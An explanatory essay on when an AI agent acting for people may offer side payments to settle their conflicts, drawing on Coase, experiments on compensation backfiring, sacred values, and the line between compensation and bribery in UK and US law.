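# When an AI agent may offer compensation to settle conflicts among the people it serves

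## What a side payment is and which roles an agent can hold

A side payment is money, or something else of value, that someone gives another person to get them to accept an outcome or change what they do. Economists also call it a transfer. Airlines make side payments when they pay passengers on a full flight to take a later one. An artificial intelligence (AI) agent, a program that sends messages, makes bookings or spends money for the people it serves, can also arrange side payments.

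Suppose Ana and Ben both want the only Friday workshop slot, which Ben has booked. The slot is worth €90 to Ana and €60 to Ben. If Ana pays Ben €70 for it, she gains €20 and he gains €10, for a total of €30. Any price above €60 and below €90 leaves both better off and only changes how they split the €30.

The least Ben would accept and the most Ana would pay are their reservation values. Each is how much more Friday is worth to that person than their next best option. If a Monday slot that suited Ben almost as well came free, his minimum might fall from €60 to €15.

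Compensation is a side payment that makes up for a loss the recipient bears under the settlement. Ben loses €60 of value by giving way, so €70 compensates him in full and leaves him €10 better off. A payment of €40 would leave him €20 short. Paying €70 to a colleague who never wanted Friday would not be compensation, because that colleague loses nothing.

A payer may offer a side payment out of self-interest. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026), a game theory paper, treats a transfer as a way to secure someone's conduct. The payer will offer up to the loss they would otherwise suffer, and the recipient will accept once the money covers the gain they give up. In that model, the recipient earns the payment by not departing from an assigned course of action, so a side payment can reward Ben for staying put as well as for moving.

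Ben can sell because he has an entitlement, which is what a party may keep or do if the parties don't agree. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue that every legal system must decide which side to favour when interests conflict, because otherwise the stronger or shrewder person wins. In a workshop, the booking rules make that decision.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Its deployer is the organisation that puts it into service and sets its rules. Ana may be the principal of an assistant that a software company deploys, and the company may care about things she does not, such as closing many deals quickly.

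### Coase's argument and its conditions

The standard case for settling conflicts by payment comes from the economist Ronald Coase. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) argues that protecting B from A also harms A, whereas earlier economists had mostly asked how to restrain the person who causes harm. The important question is which harm is more serious, and the parties can often work that out between themselves.

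His cattle example has the same structure as the Friday slot. A farmer earns a net $2 from a piece of land. A neighbour's cattle do $3 of damage to the crop there, and the neighbour has to pay for it. The neighbour would pay any amount under $3 for the farmer to leave the land uncultivated, and the farmer would accept any amount over $2.

Coase then considered what happens when the rights are reversed. In an 1879 English case, a doctor won an order against a confectioner whose machinery shook his consulting room. If the machinery added more to the confectioner's income than it took from the doctor's, the confectioner could pay the doctor to put up with it. If the confectioner had won, the doctor would have had to pay him to stop the machinery. Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the judgment affects who pays but not whether the machinery runs.

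The same reversal works for Ana and Ben. If Ana held the booking, Ben would offer at most €60 and she would refuse anything under €90, so she would keep the slot. Ana uses the workshop on Friday whoever holds the booking, but at a price of €70, Ben ends with €70 if the booking is his and nothing if it is hers. An agent that is careless about who holds the booking can give the slot to the person who values it more and still deprive the other of €70.

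The argument depends on three conditions. First, the rights must be clear, because nobody can buy a slot without knowing who owns it. If the calendar shows Ben's name but Ana has an email promising her the same Friday, each will expect the other to pay.

A trade also requires that the gain exceed the costs of bargaining, which Coase listed as finding the other party, telling them what one wants and on what terms, negotiating, and drawing up the contract. If Ana and Ben would each lose €20 worth of time haggling over a €30 gain, Ben keeps the slot. These costs rise with the number of people affected, as when a factory's smoke drifts over a whole district.

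Finally, both sides must keep the deal. If Ben can take Ana's €70 and still turn up on Friday, she has paid for nothing. Coase included checking that people keep their terms in the costs of bargaining.

Much of the recent interest in AI agents rests on the second condition. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, expects AI to collapse the costs of finding people, negotiating with them and enforcing what they agree. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on markets with AI agents, also predicts a dramatic fall in these costs, which economists call transaction costs. That would make possible many trades as small as the Friday one. It would do little about unclear rights, and a fast agent working from a wrong calendar will still pay the wrong person.

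Economists later turned Coase's argument into what they called the "Coase theorem". In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) finds dozens of versions, many inconsistent with one another, and notes that Coase did not regard the idea as his article's central insight. Coase had meant it as a fiction that would direct attention to the real costs of coordination. Medema's own version separates two claims. The first is that if the parties are rational and transactions are costless, resources go to an efficient use no matter who starts with the rights. The second, stronger claim is that resources go to the *same* use under every assignment of rights. This requires further assumptions, including that a lack of wealth does not stop people from registering what things are worth to them.

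That assumption fails easily. Suppose the Friday slot would earn Ana €90 next month, but she has only €50 today and nobody will lend her the rest. Whoever starts with the booking now keeps it, so the starting rights do decide who uses the slot. Calabresi and Melamed point out that willingness to pay depends on how rich a person is, and that assigning entitlements itself makes some people richer. A high offer is therefore imperfect evidence of a strong need.

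Free and binding contracts don't guarantee a good result either. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, proved that parties who can all promise one another payments before they act may still reach an inefficient outcome, because each designs its promises to steer the others to its own advantage. The problem hardly arises with one buyer, one seller and one slot.

### Representative, mediator and shared agent

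Coase's farmer and doctor bargained for themselves. When an agent handles the offer instead, its duties depend on whom it serves and what it can do without anyone's consent. The same AI model could fill any of the three roles below.

A **representative** acts for one party to a conflict. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines such an agent as a personal advocate bound to its principal's interests. Suppose Ana's representative offers Ben €70 and he accepts. Ana may ask whether she authorized it to spend €70, and whether Ben would have settled for €62. Ben may expect it to be honest with him, but not to seek the best price for him. If he has his own representative, he can complain to it that Ana would have paid up to €85.

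Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each agent with its own user is not enough to prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. For example, two perfectly loyal representatives can still be in conflict over €30.

A **mediator** is a neutral agent that helps the parties agree and cannot impose a result. This follows human practice, where the Singapore Convention on Mediation, quoted in a United Nations (2025) lecture, describes a mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution". *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) describes two arrangements for software agents that control power grids. In one, each application has an agent, and the agents trade offers directly. In the other, a separate mediator agent collects their proposals, evaluates the conflicts and returns revised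 compromises.

Suppose that Ana would pay at most €90 and Ben would accept at least €60. Each tells a mediator their limit in private, and it proposes €70. Nobody has to accept, so the proposal raises a question of impartiality more than one of authority over Ana's money. It gives Ana €20 of the gain and Ben €10, and Ben can fairly ask why. An even split at €75 would answer that objection, but it can reveal Ana's limit. If Ben knows that the mediator always splits the gain evenly, he can work out her €90 from the €75 and his own €60. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (American Bar Association, American Arbitration Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, 2005) forbid a mediator to pass on what it heard in private session, directly or indirectly, without the consent of the person who disclosed it, so a formula can breach them even if the mediator never mentions Ana's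 limit.

Game theorists use "mediator" more widely. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026) also use the term for entities that forbid certain choices or pay people to make different ones. Ana and Ben need to know which kind they have, because only a mediator in the narrower sense leaves each of them free to walk away with nothing changed.

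A **shared agent** serves all the parties and may allocate things among them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares one coordinator acting for every user of a common calendar or budget with a separate agent for each user. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the shared agent's task. Each user is a principal with a utility *U*, a number for how well an outcome serves that user, and a priority weight *w* that someone outside the agent must specify. The agent chooses the action with the largest weighted sum, *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ and so on, within limits on whose instructions take precedence and on what it may disclose to whom.

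With equal weights and values in euros, the formula gives Ana the Friday slot, because 90 exceeds 60. (Ben would keep it only if his weight were more than one and a half times hers.) A payment of €70 from Ana to Ben takes 70 from her term and adds 70 to his, so the sum stays the same. An agent that only maximises the total therefore has no reason to compensate Ben. If his booking is to count, the deployer has to write that into the limits.

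If the shared agent moves the booking to Ana and transfers €70 from her account to Ben's, Ben's first objection will be that nobody asked him. Calabresi and Melamed's distinction between property rules and liability rules applies here. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price its holder accepts, and the holder can refuse. Under a liability rule, someone may take it by paying a value that a third party sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. The representative and the mediator leave Ben with the protection of a property rule, but the shared agent has put him under a liability rule, so someone must have given it that power and someone must answer for the figure of €70.

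An agent can also change roles partway through a dispute. A mediator that moves the booking after Ben says no has become a shared agent. The mediators' standards require the parties' consent before a mediator takes on an additional role in the same dispute. The case for such a rule is stronger with software, because a single change of permissions can switch the agent's role and the parties may not notice.

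### Who provides the money

In the example so far, Ana has paid the €70. It could instead come from the deployer or from a common fund. In the table, fourteen workshop members, including Ana and Ben, have each put €5 into such a fund.

| Source of the €70 | Ana | Ben | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +€20 | +€10 | €0 | +€30 |
| The deployer | +€90 | +€10 | −€70 (deployer) | +€30 |
| The common fund | +€85 | +€5 | −€60 (twelve other members) | +€30 |

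The total is the same in every row because a payment only moves money around. The rows differ in who pays and in whether anyone has tested that the exchange is worth making. If Ana pays the €70 herself, that is evidence that Friday is worth at least that much to her. But if the deployer pays, she would take the slot even if it were worth only €20 to her, and moving it would then destroy €40 of value.

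The deployer may still have good reason to pay, for instance if its own system booked two people into one slot. A common fund makes sense where the same members face the same conflicts month after month and each expects to be on either side at different times. But twelve people then help pay for a trade they took no part in, so they have a claim to a say in the fund's rules.

A third party can sometimes settle a conflict by promising a payment it never has to make. Madmon and Tennenholtz give the example of two firms whose negotiating agents must use the same message format. One firm prefers free text, the other a structured protocol, and a mismatch hurts both. A third party promises a bonus to either firm if it chooses free text and the other does not. Free text is then the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both choose it and no bonus is owed. The promise has to be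 credible, and Madmon and Tennenholtz add that many open or decentralised systems have no central authority able to make or enforce such payments.

An agent's role doesn't determine whose money it offers, but some combinations of role and source are problematic. A mediator that pays Ben from the deployer's budget to get him to agree is no longer obviously neutral. Under the 2005 standards, human mediators should not give anything of value that raises a question about their impartiality.

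### The order of decisions

Before anyone pays €70, whoever designs or authorises the agent needs to answer a series of questions in order. If the answer to any of the first three is "no", the agent should not make the offer, and the remaining questions can be skipped.

1. Is this a conflict that money can properly settle?
2. Would the payment compensate Ben, or would it bribe someone to neglect a duty?
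3. Does the offer leave Ben a fair and free choice, or does it work through pressure, deception or need?
4. What may the agent offer, to whom, up to what sum and with whose approval?
5. How much should it offer when both parties' interests are known, given what each would get if the talks failed?
6. How should the amount change when Ana or Ben may misstate what Friday is worth?
7. Should the parties bind themselves to payments before either of them acts?
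8. How should the agent put the offer, and what counts as consent?
9. What stops people from inventing grievances, or making threats, in order to collect?

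## Deciding whether money suits the conflict

Payment lets two people settle a conflict while they still disagree about the issue behind it. Ben can sell Ana the Friday slot without agreeing that her work matters more than his, as long as he prefers €70 to a day in the workshop. But in some conflicts an offer of money makes people angrier or less willing to give way, so an agent should check whether that is likely before it mentions a sum.

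### The case for paying in small disputes

Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote his essay in a personal capacity, argues that people resort to bans and political fights over things like leaf blowers because bargaining takes too much time and effort. A personal agent could bargain quickly and easily, taking detailed preferences into account. Its principal might, for example, tolerate loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, or share a car if the detour adds less than ten minutes.

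One of his examples is a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent announces a price for diesel trucks to enter. A delivery firm's agent compares that price with the cost of another route, then pays or reroutes the truck. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest way to hospital, the agents drop the price to zero. A simple ban on emissions would treat the delivery and the hospital trip the same way.

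The same reasoning makes the Friday trade worthwhile despite the cost of haggling. If agents cut that cost to €1 each, €28 of the €30 gain remains. Krier expects people to start with disputes of about this size, such as those over the office thermostat or who does which household chores.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Peyman Shahidi and four co-authors add that an agent needs only computing power to negotiate, so it can run many negotiations at once and keep them going for months. The economists also warn that when AI lets people tailor job applications with almost no effort, employers receive far more applications and find it harder to pick the right person. Ben could have the same trouble if a dozen members' agents all bid for his Friday.

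People also learn less from an offer that takes little effort to make. If Ana walks over to ask Ben for the slot, he can see that she cares about it, but he learns very little from a message that her agent sends to every booking holder. A reader commenting at the Cosmos Institute, which published Krier's essay, similarly argued that some of the friction in bargaining is useful because people reveal what they want by overcoming it.

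Shahidi and his co-authors call the overall effect on welfare an empirical question. Their examples mostly come from markets such as shopping, hiring and renting, where everyone already expects to pay. These examples give little guidance on whether neighbours or relatives want to be paid.

### Richer people and better agents

Critics of this vision worry that the rich would win the bargains, partly because they could buy better agents. Another commenter at the Cosmos Institute suggested that a more powerful agent might cheat the payment system, and that AI agents might differ in intelligence far more than people do. Krier's essay answers the general worry by arguing that computing gets cheap quickly, so a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Governments or charities could also provide everyone with a basic agent, much as public defenders represent people who cannot afford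 a lawyer.

*The Coasean Singularity?* partly supports him. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and the gains from a better agent probably diminish at some point. But if an agent performs better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes, and a richer party could pay for a more thorough negotiator.

A basic agent does not help someone who cannot afford the price, however much they need the slot. Unequal wealth also distorts any sum an agent calculates from what each party would pay. Krier suggests that people could settle some matters by equal votes instead of payments, or that everyone could receive the same allowance of credits to spend as they like. He would reserve generous targeted help for health care, education and democratic decisions, and specifically excludes disputes over garage parking. In a dispute as small as the Friday one, a poorer member would therefore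 depend on the equal allowance.

Krier is also unclear about when votes should replace prices. He says equal votes should decide the character of a neighbourhood, yet he also describes a developer buying homeowners' consent to an ugly building. Whoever deploys an agent in a workshop has to decide in advance which conflicts money may settle. If two members with similar incomes both want Friday, money is a reasonable way to find out who needs it more. But when a well-paid consultant competes with a student, their offers mostly reflect their incomes, and equal credits or taking turns would be fairer.

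A third commenter objected that "much of this world is possible today, and humans *hate* it". Several experiments have tested how people react when someone puts a price on a conflict.

### Experiments in which money failed or backfired

In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee studied how Swiss residents felt about accepting a nuclear waste site. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), 50.8% of the 305 residents in one survey were willing to accept the site, but only 24.6% were when the question included compensation. Among the 206 residents in another survey, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The size of the payment, which ran to thousands of dollars a person, made no difference.

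Economists call this crowding out, when a payment weakens a motive people already had, in this case civic-mindedness. Alternatively, residents may have taken the offer as a sign of danger, reasoning that nobody would pay thousands of dollars for a harmless favour. The surveys recorded what people said they would accept, which may differ from how they would vote.

An agent could cause the same problem on a small scale. Suppose Ben would have given up Friday as a favour if Ana had explained her deadline. If her agent starts by offering him €20, it turns the favour into a sale at a third of his price, and he refuses.

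In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied disputes with far higher stakes. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals that required a painful concession. A third of the participants read the basic deal. Another third read the same deal with an added material benefit, such as money or a life free of violence. The remaining third read the basic deal with the other side also making a symbolic concession over something it held sacred.

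Under one deal, for example, Palestinians would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. In the version with money, Israel would pay each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years. In the symbolic version, Israel would formally give up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank. The basic deal already gave Palestinians a state there, so this added nothing material.

All the participants opposed the concessions, but some would refuse them however great the benefit to their people. These moral absolutists, as the researchers called them, made up 46% of the settlers and 54% of the students. A material benefit reduced opposition among the other participants, as an economist would expect, but it increased the absolutists' anger and their support for violent opposition. Symbolic concessions reduced both among absolutists. Among the students, they roughly halved the odds of intense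 anger and disgust, though they did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would work.

These deals were hypothetical too, and the participants reported feelings and opinions. The anthropologist Scott Atran, one of the researchers, extends the finding to Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians in a piece for the Library of Social Science (2016). This is further work by the same group, so it is weaker support than an independent replication would be.

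In earlier laboratory experiments, however, mostly with North American students, people gave up supposedly absolute commitments fairly easily, and some psychologists concluded that such values were only "pseudosacred". Ginges and colleagues replied that those experiments used unrealistic scenarios, so they studied people with a real stake in the dispute. Someone who says "not at any price" may still accept a high enough offer, but an agent that tests this by raising its bid risks making a true absolutist angrier.

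Experiments on wind farms are more encouraging. British developers often pay into a fund for the communities near a wind farm, and some newspapers have called the payments bribes. In 2014, Walker, Wiersma and Bailey described a possible offshore wind farm to 311 people. Those who read about community payments supported the wind farm more than those who did not. The difference disappeared when the description added that some people considered the payments bribery.

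Walker, Russel and Kurz (2017), in *Community benefits or community bribes*, then looked for a way to prevent that loss. They delivered questionnaires to 1,750 households in Torbay, on the English coast, and received 229 usable replies. A control group read about a possible wind farm with no mention of payments. Everyone else read about payments and the accusation of bribery. Some of them were told that government policy required the payments, and others that developers made them voluntarily.

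Support averaged 4.15 in the control group and was 0.79 points higher when policy required the payments. Voluntary payments raised support by 0.19 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Whether the developer denied bribery, admitted an interest or said nothing about its motives made no significant difference.

Offering money significantly reduced support in Switzerland, but at worst it had no significant effect in the two wind farm experiments. Required payments worked better than voluntary ones because people expected to gain more from the wind farm, not because they saw the payments as less of a bribe. Walker and colleagues suggest that residents may have taken a voluntary offer as a sign of serious harm, or doubted that the developer would pay.

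Only 13% of the households replied, and a wind farm is very different from a workshop. Still, the result suggests that a published rule giving a set sum to anyone who gives up a confirmed slot may be more welcome than a private offer from the agent of someone who wants that slot. A deployer could try such a rule inexpensively.

### What people think they are selling

Whether money will help settle a dispute depends on what each person believes they would be giving up, so an agent cannot judge this from the subject of the dispute. The settlers in the 2007 study were all thinking about the same land, and a little over half of them did not rule out trading it.

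Money best suits conflicts over things like a workshop slot or an airline seat, because the recipient can spend it on whatever replaces the loss. In these conflicts, people mostly lose the use of something for a while. They can usually name a substitute, and they have seen others buy and sell similar things.

Offering money is harder to justify when someone has a duty to act, because a person who would have done it out of duty may think the payer doubts they would do it unpaid. If Ben is responsible for checking the lathe before anyone uses it, Ana's agent should remind him to do the check without offering him money. Paying him to skip the check would be worse, and might be bribery.

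People also believe that some rights should not be traded at all. Psychologists call the values behind such beliefs sacred. *Omission and Compromise*, a study of political groups in Italy, defines a sacred value as a moral value that people treat as having infinite or transcendental meaning, which rules out comparisons and exchanges. Sacred values need not be religious, and common examples are human life, rights and health. Similarly, the law forbids the sale of some entitlements, even between a willing buyer and a willing seller. Calabresi and Melamed call these entitlements inalienable. If a workshop reserves its one accessible bench for a member who uses a wheelchair, an agent should not invite bids for it.

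An insult creates a different kind of grievance from lost time. Suppose Ben hears that Ana called his project a waste of bench time. Paying him €70 would make up for the lost Friday but wouldn't address the remark, and a larger sum might look like an attempt to buy his silence about it.

Finally, money cannot repair some losses. If Ben needs Friday to finish a present for a friend who is dying, a slot next month is useless to him, and there may be no price at which he would give Friday up. Courts award money after an irreparable injury because nothing better is available by then, but that does not make it acceptable to offer the same sum beforehand for permission to cause the injury. Even Krier accepts that some harms cannot be priced. His examples are catastrophic harms, such as those from an engineered pathogen, which he leaves to the state.

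### Settling the conflict without money

If Ana and Ben both want the workshop every Friday, they can take turns. Suppose each Friday is worth €90 to her and €60 to him. Taking turns gives them a combined average value of €75 a week, which is €15 less than if Ana always had the slot and paid Ben. But nobody has to prove what Friday is worth or find the cash, and neither of them loses access for good.

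They could settle a one-time conflict by drawing lots. *Fairness and competence in democratic decisions* (Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey, 1997) compared lotteries with markets as ways to choose a site for nuclear waste. Some people preferred lotteries because they seemed fairer, but neither method was always popular, and lotteries were acceptable only among options that were already efficient. In the workshop, that would mean drawing only among members who are ready to use the slot, not those who would book it just in case.

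A swap can beat both methods if the parties' priorities differ. Say Ana has booked the following Friday, which is worth €60 to her and €90 to Ben. If they swap Fridays, each gains €30. If the second Friday, like the first, is worth €90 to Ana and €60 to Ben, neither gains from the swap.

The same logic applies to trades across different issues. Ana might have a storage locker worth €15 to her and €75 to Ben. If she trades it for his Friday, she gains €75 and he gains €15. People often miss such trades because they argue about one issue at a time, but an AI mediator that knows both sides' priorities could suggest them. The agent should still check that each item is something its holder would consider trading, because bringing a locker into an argument about an insult gives the parties more to resent.

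An apology addresses the insult. In one of the deals that Ginges and colleagues tested, Israel recognised the Palestinians' right to a state and apologised for the wrongs done to them. The deal combined the two, so we can't tell how much the apology contributed. The researchers also quote a Hamas spokesman who said in 2006 that Israel should first apologise for 1948, and then the two sides could negotiate over the right of return. A former Israeli general told them that Israel could deal with Hamas once Hamas recognised Israel's right to exist.

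Both men put the symbolic step before the bargaining. *Reframing Sacred Values*, which draws on related research, says that negotiators tend to do the reverse, following the conventional wisdom that they should leave sacred values until last or offer enough money to overcome them. It argues that this is a mistake. An agent that finds an insult in a dispute should therefore address it before discussing terms.

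The agent can suggest that Ana apologise, and it can deliver what she writes. It should not write an apology and send it without her, because Ben would have a new grievance if he discovered that software had written it.

### When barter breaks down

Swaps are easy for two people but become difficult in larger groups. Suppose Ana wants Ben's Friday, Ben wants Farah's Monday and Farah wants Ana's Wednesday. No two of them can trade, although a three-way swap would give each of them the slot they want. Money solves this because Ana can pay Ben even though she has no slot he wants.

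Imas and Krishnan tested whether AI agents need money to exchange goods, given that they can search and talk much faster than people. They gave each agent one good and the goal of obtaining a different one. Each agent could take one action per round. Barter worked with very few agents, but with eight to twelve, fewer than half of the attempted exchanges succeeded.

A central planner improved the results only slightly. The experimenters then let the agents issue IOUs, which in human history may have come before money. The agents made a few more trades but never used the IOUs as currency. When the experimenters introduced money and an exchange where agents could post bids and offers, every agent got what it wanted.

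The agents received the money and the exchange together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The result also reflects the language models used more than barter itself, since a conventional program that knew what everyone had and wanted could find the three-way trade at once. Newer models might find it too. In the run with eight agents, prices never moved, so money connected the trades but did not show who wanted something most.

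A workshop could therefore get much of the benefit by giving members equal numbers of points and a shared place to post offers. *The Coasean Singularity?* describes a method that needs no currency at all. Economists have long had algorithms that match people to places using each person's ranking of the options, but few people will rank hundreds of options by hand. Agents could work out the rankings from ordinary conversation. If only Ana and Ben are involved, they need none of this. Money is useful to them if they have nothing suitable to swap.

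### Questions to ask before mentioning money

An agent can learn most of what it needs without naming a sum. It might ask Ben, "What would you need in order to give up Friday?" He can then mention money himself, ask for another day, or say that nothing would persuade him, in which case the agent should not respond by offering him money.

The table applies six questions to the workshop slot and to two harder disputes. In one, Nadia's band rehearses in her flat until 11 p.m., and Tom, who lives below, has a newborn. In the other, Julia spends fifteen hours a week caring for her mother, and her brother Marc, who lives abroad, is thinking of offering her €600 a month to continue.

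| Question | Workshop slot | Noise | Parent's care |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the person losing? | A day's use of the workshop | Sleep, for Tom and the baby | Pay and free time, and some of her ease with her mother |
| Does anyone see a duty or a right in it? | No | Yes: the building has quiet hours from 10 p.m. | Yes: both children feel a duty, and their mother has a right to choose how she lives |
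| Has anyone given offence? | No | Nadia called Tom a crank in the residents' chat | Julia feels that Marc has abandoned her |
| Could they swap, take turns or change the arrangement? | Yes, if Ana has a day that Ben wants | The band could rehearse earlier | Marc could do the paperwork and take over for a month each summer |
| Who else needs a say? | Nobody | Other neighbours | Their mother |
| May the agent suggest money? | Yes | Later, for soundproofing | Only to Marc, for Julia's costs and lost pay |

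In the noise dispute, offering Tom €30 a night early on would mean asking him to accept money for his baby's lost sleep from someone who has just insulted him. Nadia should apologise and finish by ten, as the building's rules already require. If the evening sessions still disturb him, her agent can propose that she pay for soundproofing, which would reduce the noise rather than compensate Tom for putting up with it.

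Marc's €600 could help or hurt, depending on what he says it is for. Julia may welcome it as a replacement for the wages she has given up, but she may be furious if it seems to excuse him from visiting. If she thinks their mother would be better off in a care home, paying her to change her mind would treat their mother's welfare as something the two of them can trade.

Marc's agent is also less likely to understand what he and Julia want than Ana's is to understand what she wants. Shahidi and his co-authors note that a house seller cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, and that small errors about such complicated preferences can add up. They want agents to learn when to act alone and when to defer to their principals. Here the agent should find out what Julia's care costs her, give Marc the figures and leave the conversation to him.

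## Telling compensation from a bribe

Ana could get Ben's Friday slot by paying €70 either to Ben or to the office manager who keeps the calendar. Paying Ben compensates him for losing the slot. Paying the manager is a bribe, because the manager ought to follow the booking rules and Ben would lose his slot without receiving anything.

A bribe is a payment for breaching a duty to decide or act on grounds other than the payment. *Confronting Corruption Using Integrity Pacts*, by Cragg, Idemudia and Best, defines bribery as an attempt to persuade someone in a position of responsibility to decide on grounds other than "the intrinsic merits of the case". The attempt counts even if it fails, so an agent that offers the manager €70 has done something wrong before he replies.

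### Which duties count

Philosophers broadly agree on what bribery is, but not on every detail. Drake (2021), in *Bribery and Business*, identifies three common elements: someone gives or offers something of value, they do so for a purpose, and the purpose involves wrongdoing. The thing of value need not be money. For example, a consultant who offers a politician free advice in exchange for a vote is offering a bribe.

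Accounts of bribery disagree about what kind of wrongdoing it involves. On the broadest account, paying someone to do anything improper is bribery, so it would be bribery if Ana paid another member, Farah, to scratch Ben's work. But Farah would wrong Ben in the same way if she did it for nothing, so the word "bribe" adds little. On the narrowest account, a bribe is always payment to an agent for acting against the principal. That covers the office manager but leaves out a witness, who works for neither side and can plainly take a bribe to lie.

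The third account ties bribery to the duties of an office or role, and it handles all these cases best. The legal philosopher Stuart Green holds a view of this kind, in which a person who takes a bribe is disloyal to a duty that comes with their position. The role need not be a public one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* gives the example of a bettor who pays a boxer to lose a fight. In *Official and commercial bribery* (2013), Green describes a state legislator and a company director who each help choose the site of a new building. The same businessman pays each of them $20,000 to vote for the site next to his property. The public may judge the legislator more harshly, but both men sold a vote they were supposed to cast on behalf of others.

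The law mostly follows the same idea. The UK's *Bribery Act 2010* makes it a crime to offer, promise or give someone an advantage to get them to perform a function improperly, or to reward them for having done so. It is also a crime if the person offering or giving the advantage knows that accepting it would itself be improper, as when a judge takes a present from one side in a lawsuit. Under section 4, a person performs a function improperly by breaching an expectation, set out in section 3, that they will act in good faith or impartially, or will honour a position of trust. British courts ask what a reasonable person in the UK would expect. The rules cover private business and work done for unincorporated groups, so they can apply to the manager of a members' workshop.

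In the United States, bribery of private employees is mainly a matter of state law. The New York State Senate's *Commercial bribing in the second degree* makes it an offence to give or offer any benefit to an employee, agent or fiduciary, without the consent of their employer or principal, to influence how they handle that person's affairs. (A fiduciary is someone who owes another person loyalty, such as a trustee.) The New York State Senate's *Commercial bribe receiving in the second degree* covers the person who takes the benefit. California has a similar crime but, according to Justia's *2023 California Code*, it does not apply to sums of $250 or less.

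Ana's €70 payment to the manager falls below California's threshold but would still be a bribe in the ordinary sense. A deployer shouldn't treat such a threshold as permission for smaller payments, because an agent can easily make a thousand of them.

Some libertarians think that only the recipient of a bribe does wrong. An essay in Mises Daily describes a seller who secretly pays a company's buyer to win an order. The essay argues that, from the seller's point of view, he has merely lowered his price, and that only the buyer has broken a contract. But the company still pays the full price, while its employee keeps the difference. Drake's answer, that it is generally wrong to act with the aim of getting someone else to do wrong, applies to the seller. This matters for AI agents because they will probably make more of these offers than they receive.

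### Does the recipient own what they give up?

An agent should first find out whose interest it is buying. If the workshop's rules let members transfer bookings, Ben's Friday slot is his to give to Ana. If the rules send every cancelled slot to the next person on a waiting list, Ben may use his slot or release it, but he may not choose who gets it. Paying him to hand it to Ana would then take a turn from the person at the top of the list.

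The manager can move Ben's booking, but he holds that power on the workshop's behalf. Software can easily confuse the two men's roles, because the calendar may accept a change from either of them. An agent that looks only for someone with permission to edit the entry will find the manager first. He may well accept less than Ben, perhaps €20 when Ben would want at least €60, because he loses nothing by moving the booking.

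Ownership doesn't settle every case, because people can owe others a duty in how they use what they own. Another essay in Mises Daily argues that people who deal in their own resources cannot take bribes at all. On this view, a critic who praises a restaurant for money violates nobody's property rights, since readers do not own the newspaper, and the deception will eventually damage the critic's reputation. That damage may discourage critics whom readers catch, but it does not help someone who has already chosen a bad restaurant because of a paid review. The critic owns the column but has invited readers to rely on an independent opinion, so anyone who pays for praise is still paying the critic to breach a duty to those readers.

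### Do the people they serve know and agree?

A payment to someone who acts for another person can be proper if that other person knows about it and consents. The UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), which concerned commissions on car loans, is the most useful recent judgment on when such payments are bribes. In 2014 Amy Hopcraft chose a second-hand car at a dealer, which arranged a hire purchase agreement with Close Brothers. The lender paid the dealer £183.26 for bringing in the business, and nobody told Hopcraft about the payment. She and two other customers argued that commissions like this were bribes.

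The court explained that a bribe in civil law is a payment to someone the payer knows is acting for the other side, made without that side's knowledge and consent. The recipient must also owe that side a fiduciary duty, which means single-minded loyalty that excludes the recipient's own interests. The customers lost on this point because a car dealer is trying to sell a car, as everyone involved knows, and a dealer who offers to find a good loan is not promising to set that aim aside. The judges compared the customer's trust in the dealer to a diner's trust in a wine waiter.

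When the recipient owes someone a duty of loyalty, judges disregard the payer's motive and presume that the money influenced the recipient, because they could rarely discover the actual motive or effect. The person owed that duty can recover the amount of the bribe from the payer without proving that anyone was dishonest or that the bribe caused a loss.

That approach suits AI agents better than one based on motive. Drake's definition and the British criminal offence both depend on what the payer intended or knew, which is hard to establish for a language model that has sent a friendly message and €70. A deployer can avoid the problem by forbidding its agent to pay the other side's agent unless the other side has agreed, whatever reason its agent gives for the payment.

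The consent has to be informed. In an earlier case, a lender's form told borrowers that "in certain circumstances" it paid commission to brokers. The Court of Appeal decided in 2007 that this meant the commission was not secret, which ruled out a claim for bribery even though the borrowers had not given informed consent. The Supreme Court rejected this position. The payer or the recipient must show that the principal knew all the material facts.

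How much detail a disclosure needs depends on the circumstances. In an 1873 case, a company director who was also a stockbroker disclosed too little when he told his colleagues that he was receiving a commission, but not that it was far larger than a stockbroker's usual fee. In a later case, shipowners knew that the shipbuilders were paying the owners' negotiator, a naval architect, for each ship. They didn't know the exact sums, but this was enough because the sums were unremarkable and the owners understood what he stood to gain. An agent can avoid a dispute over whether it disclosed enough by stating the exact amount.

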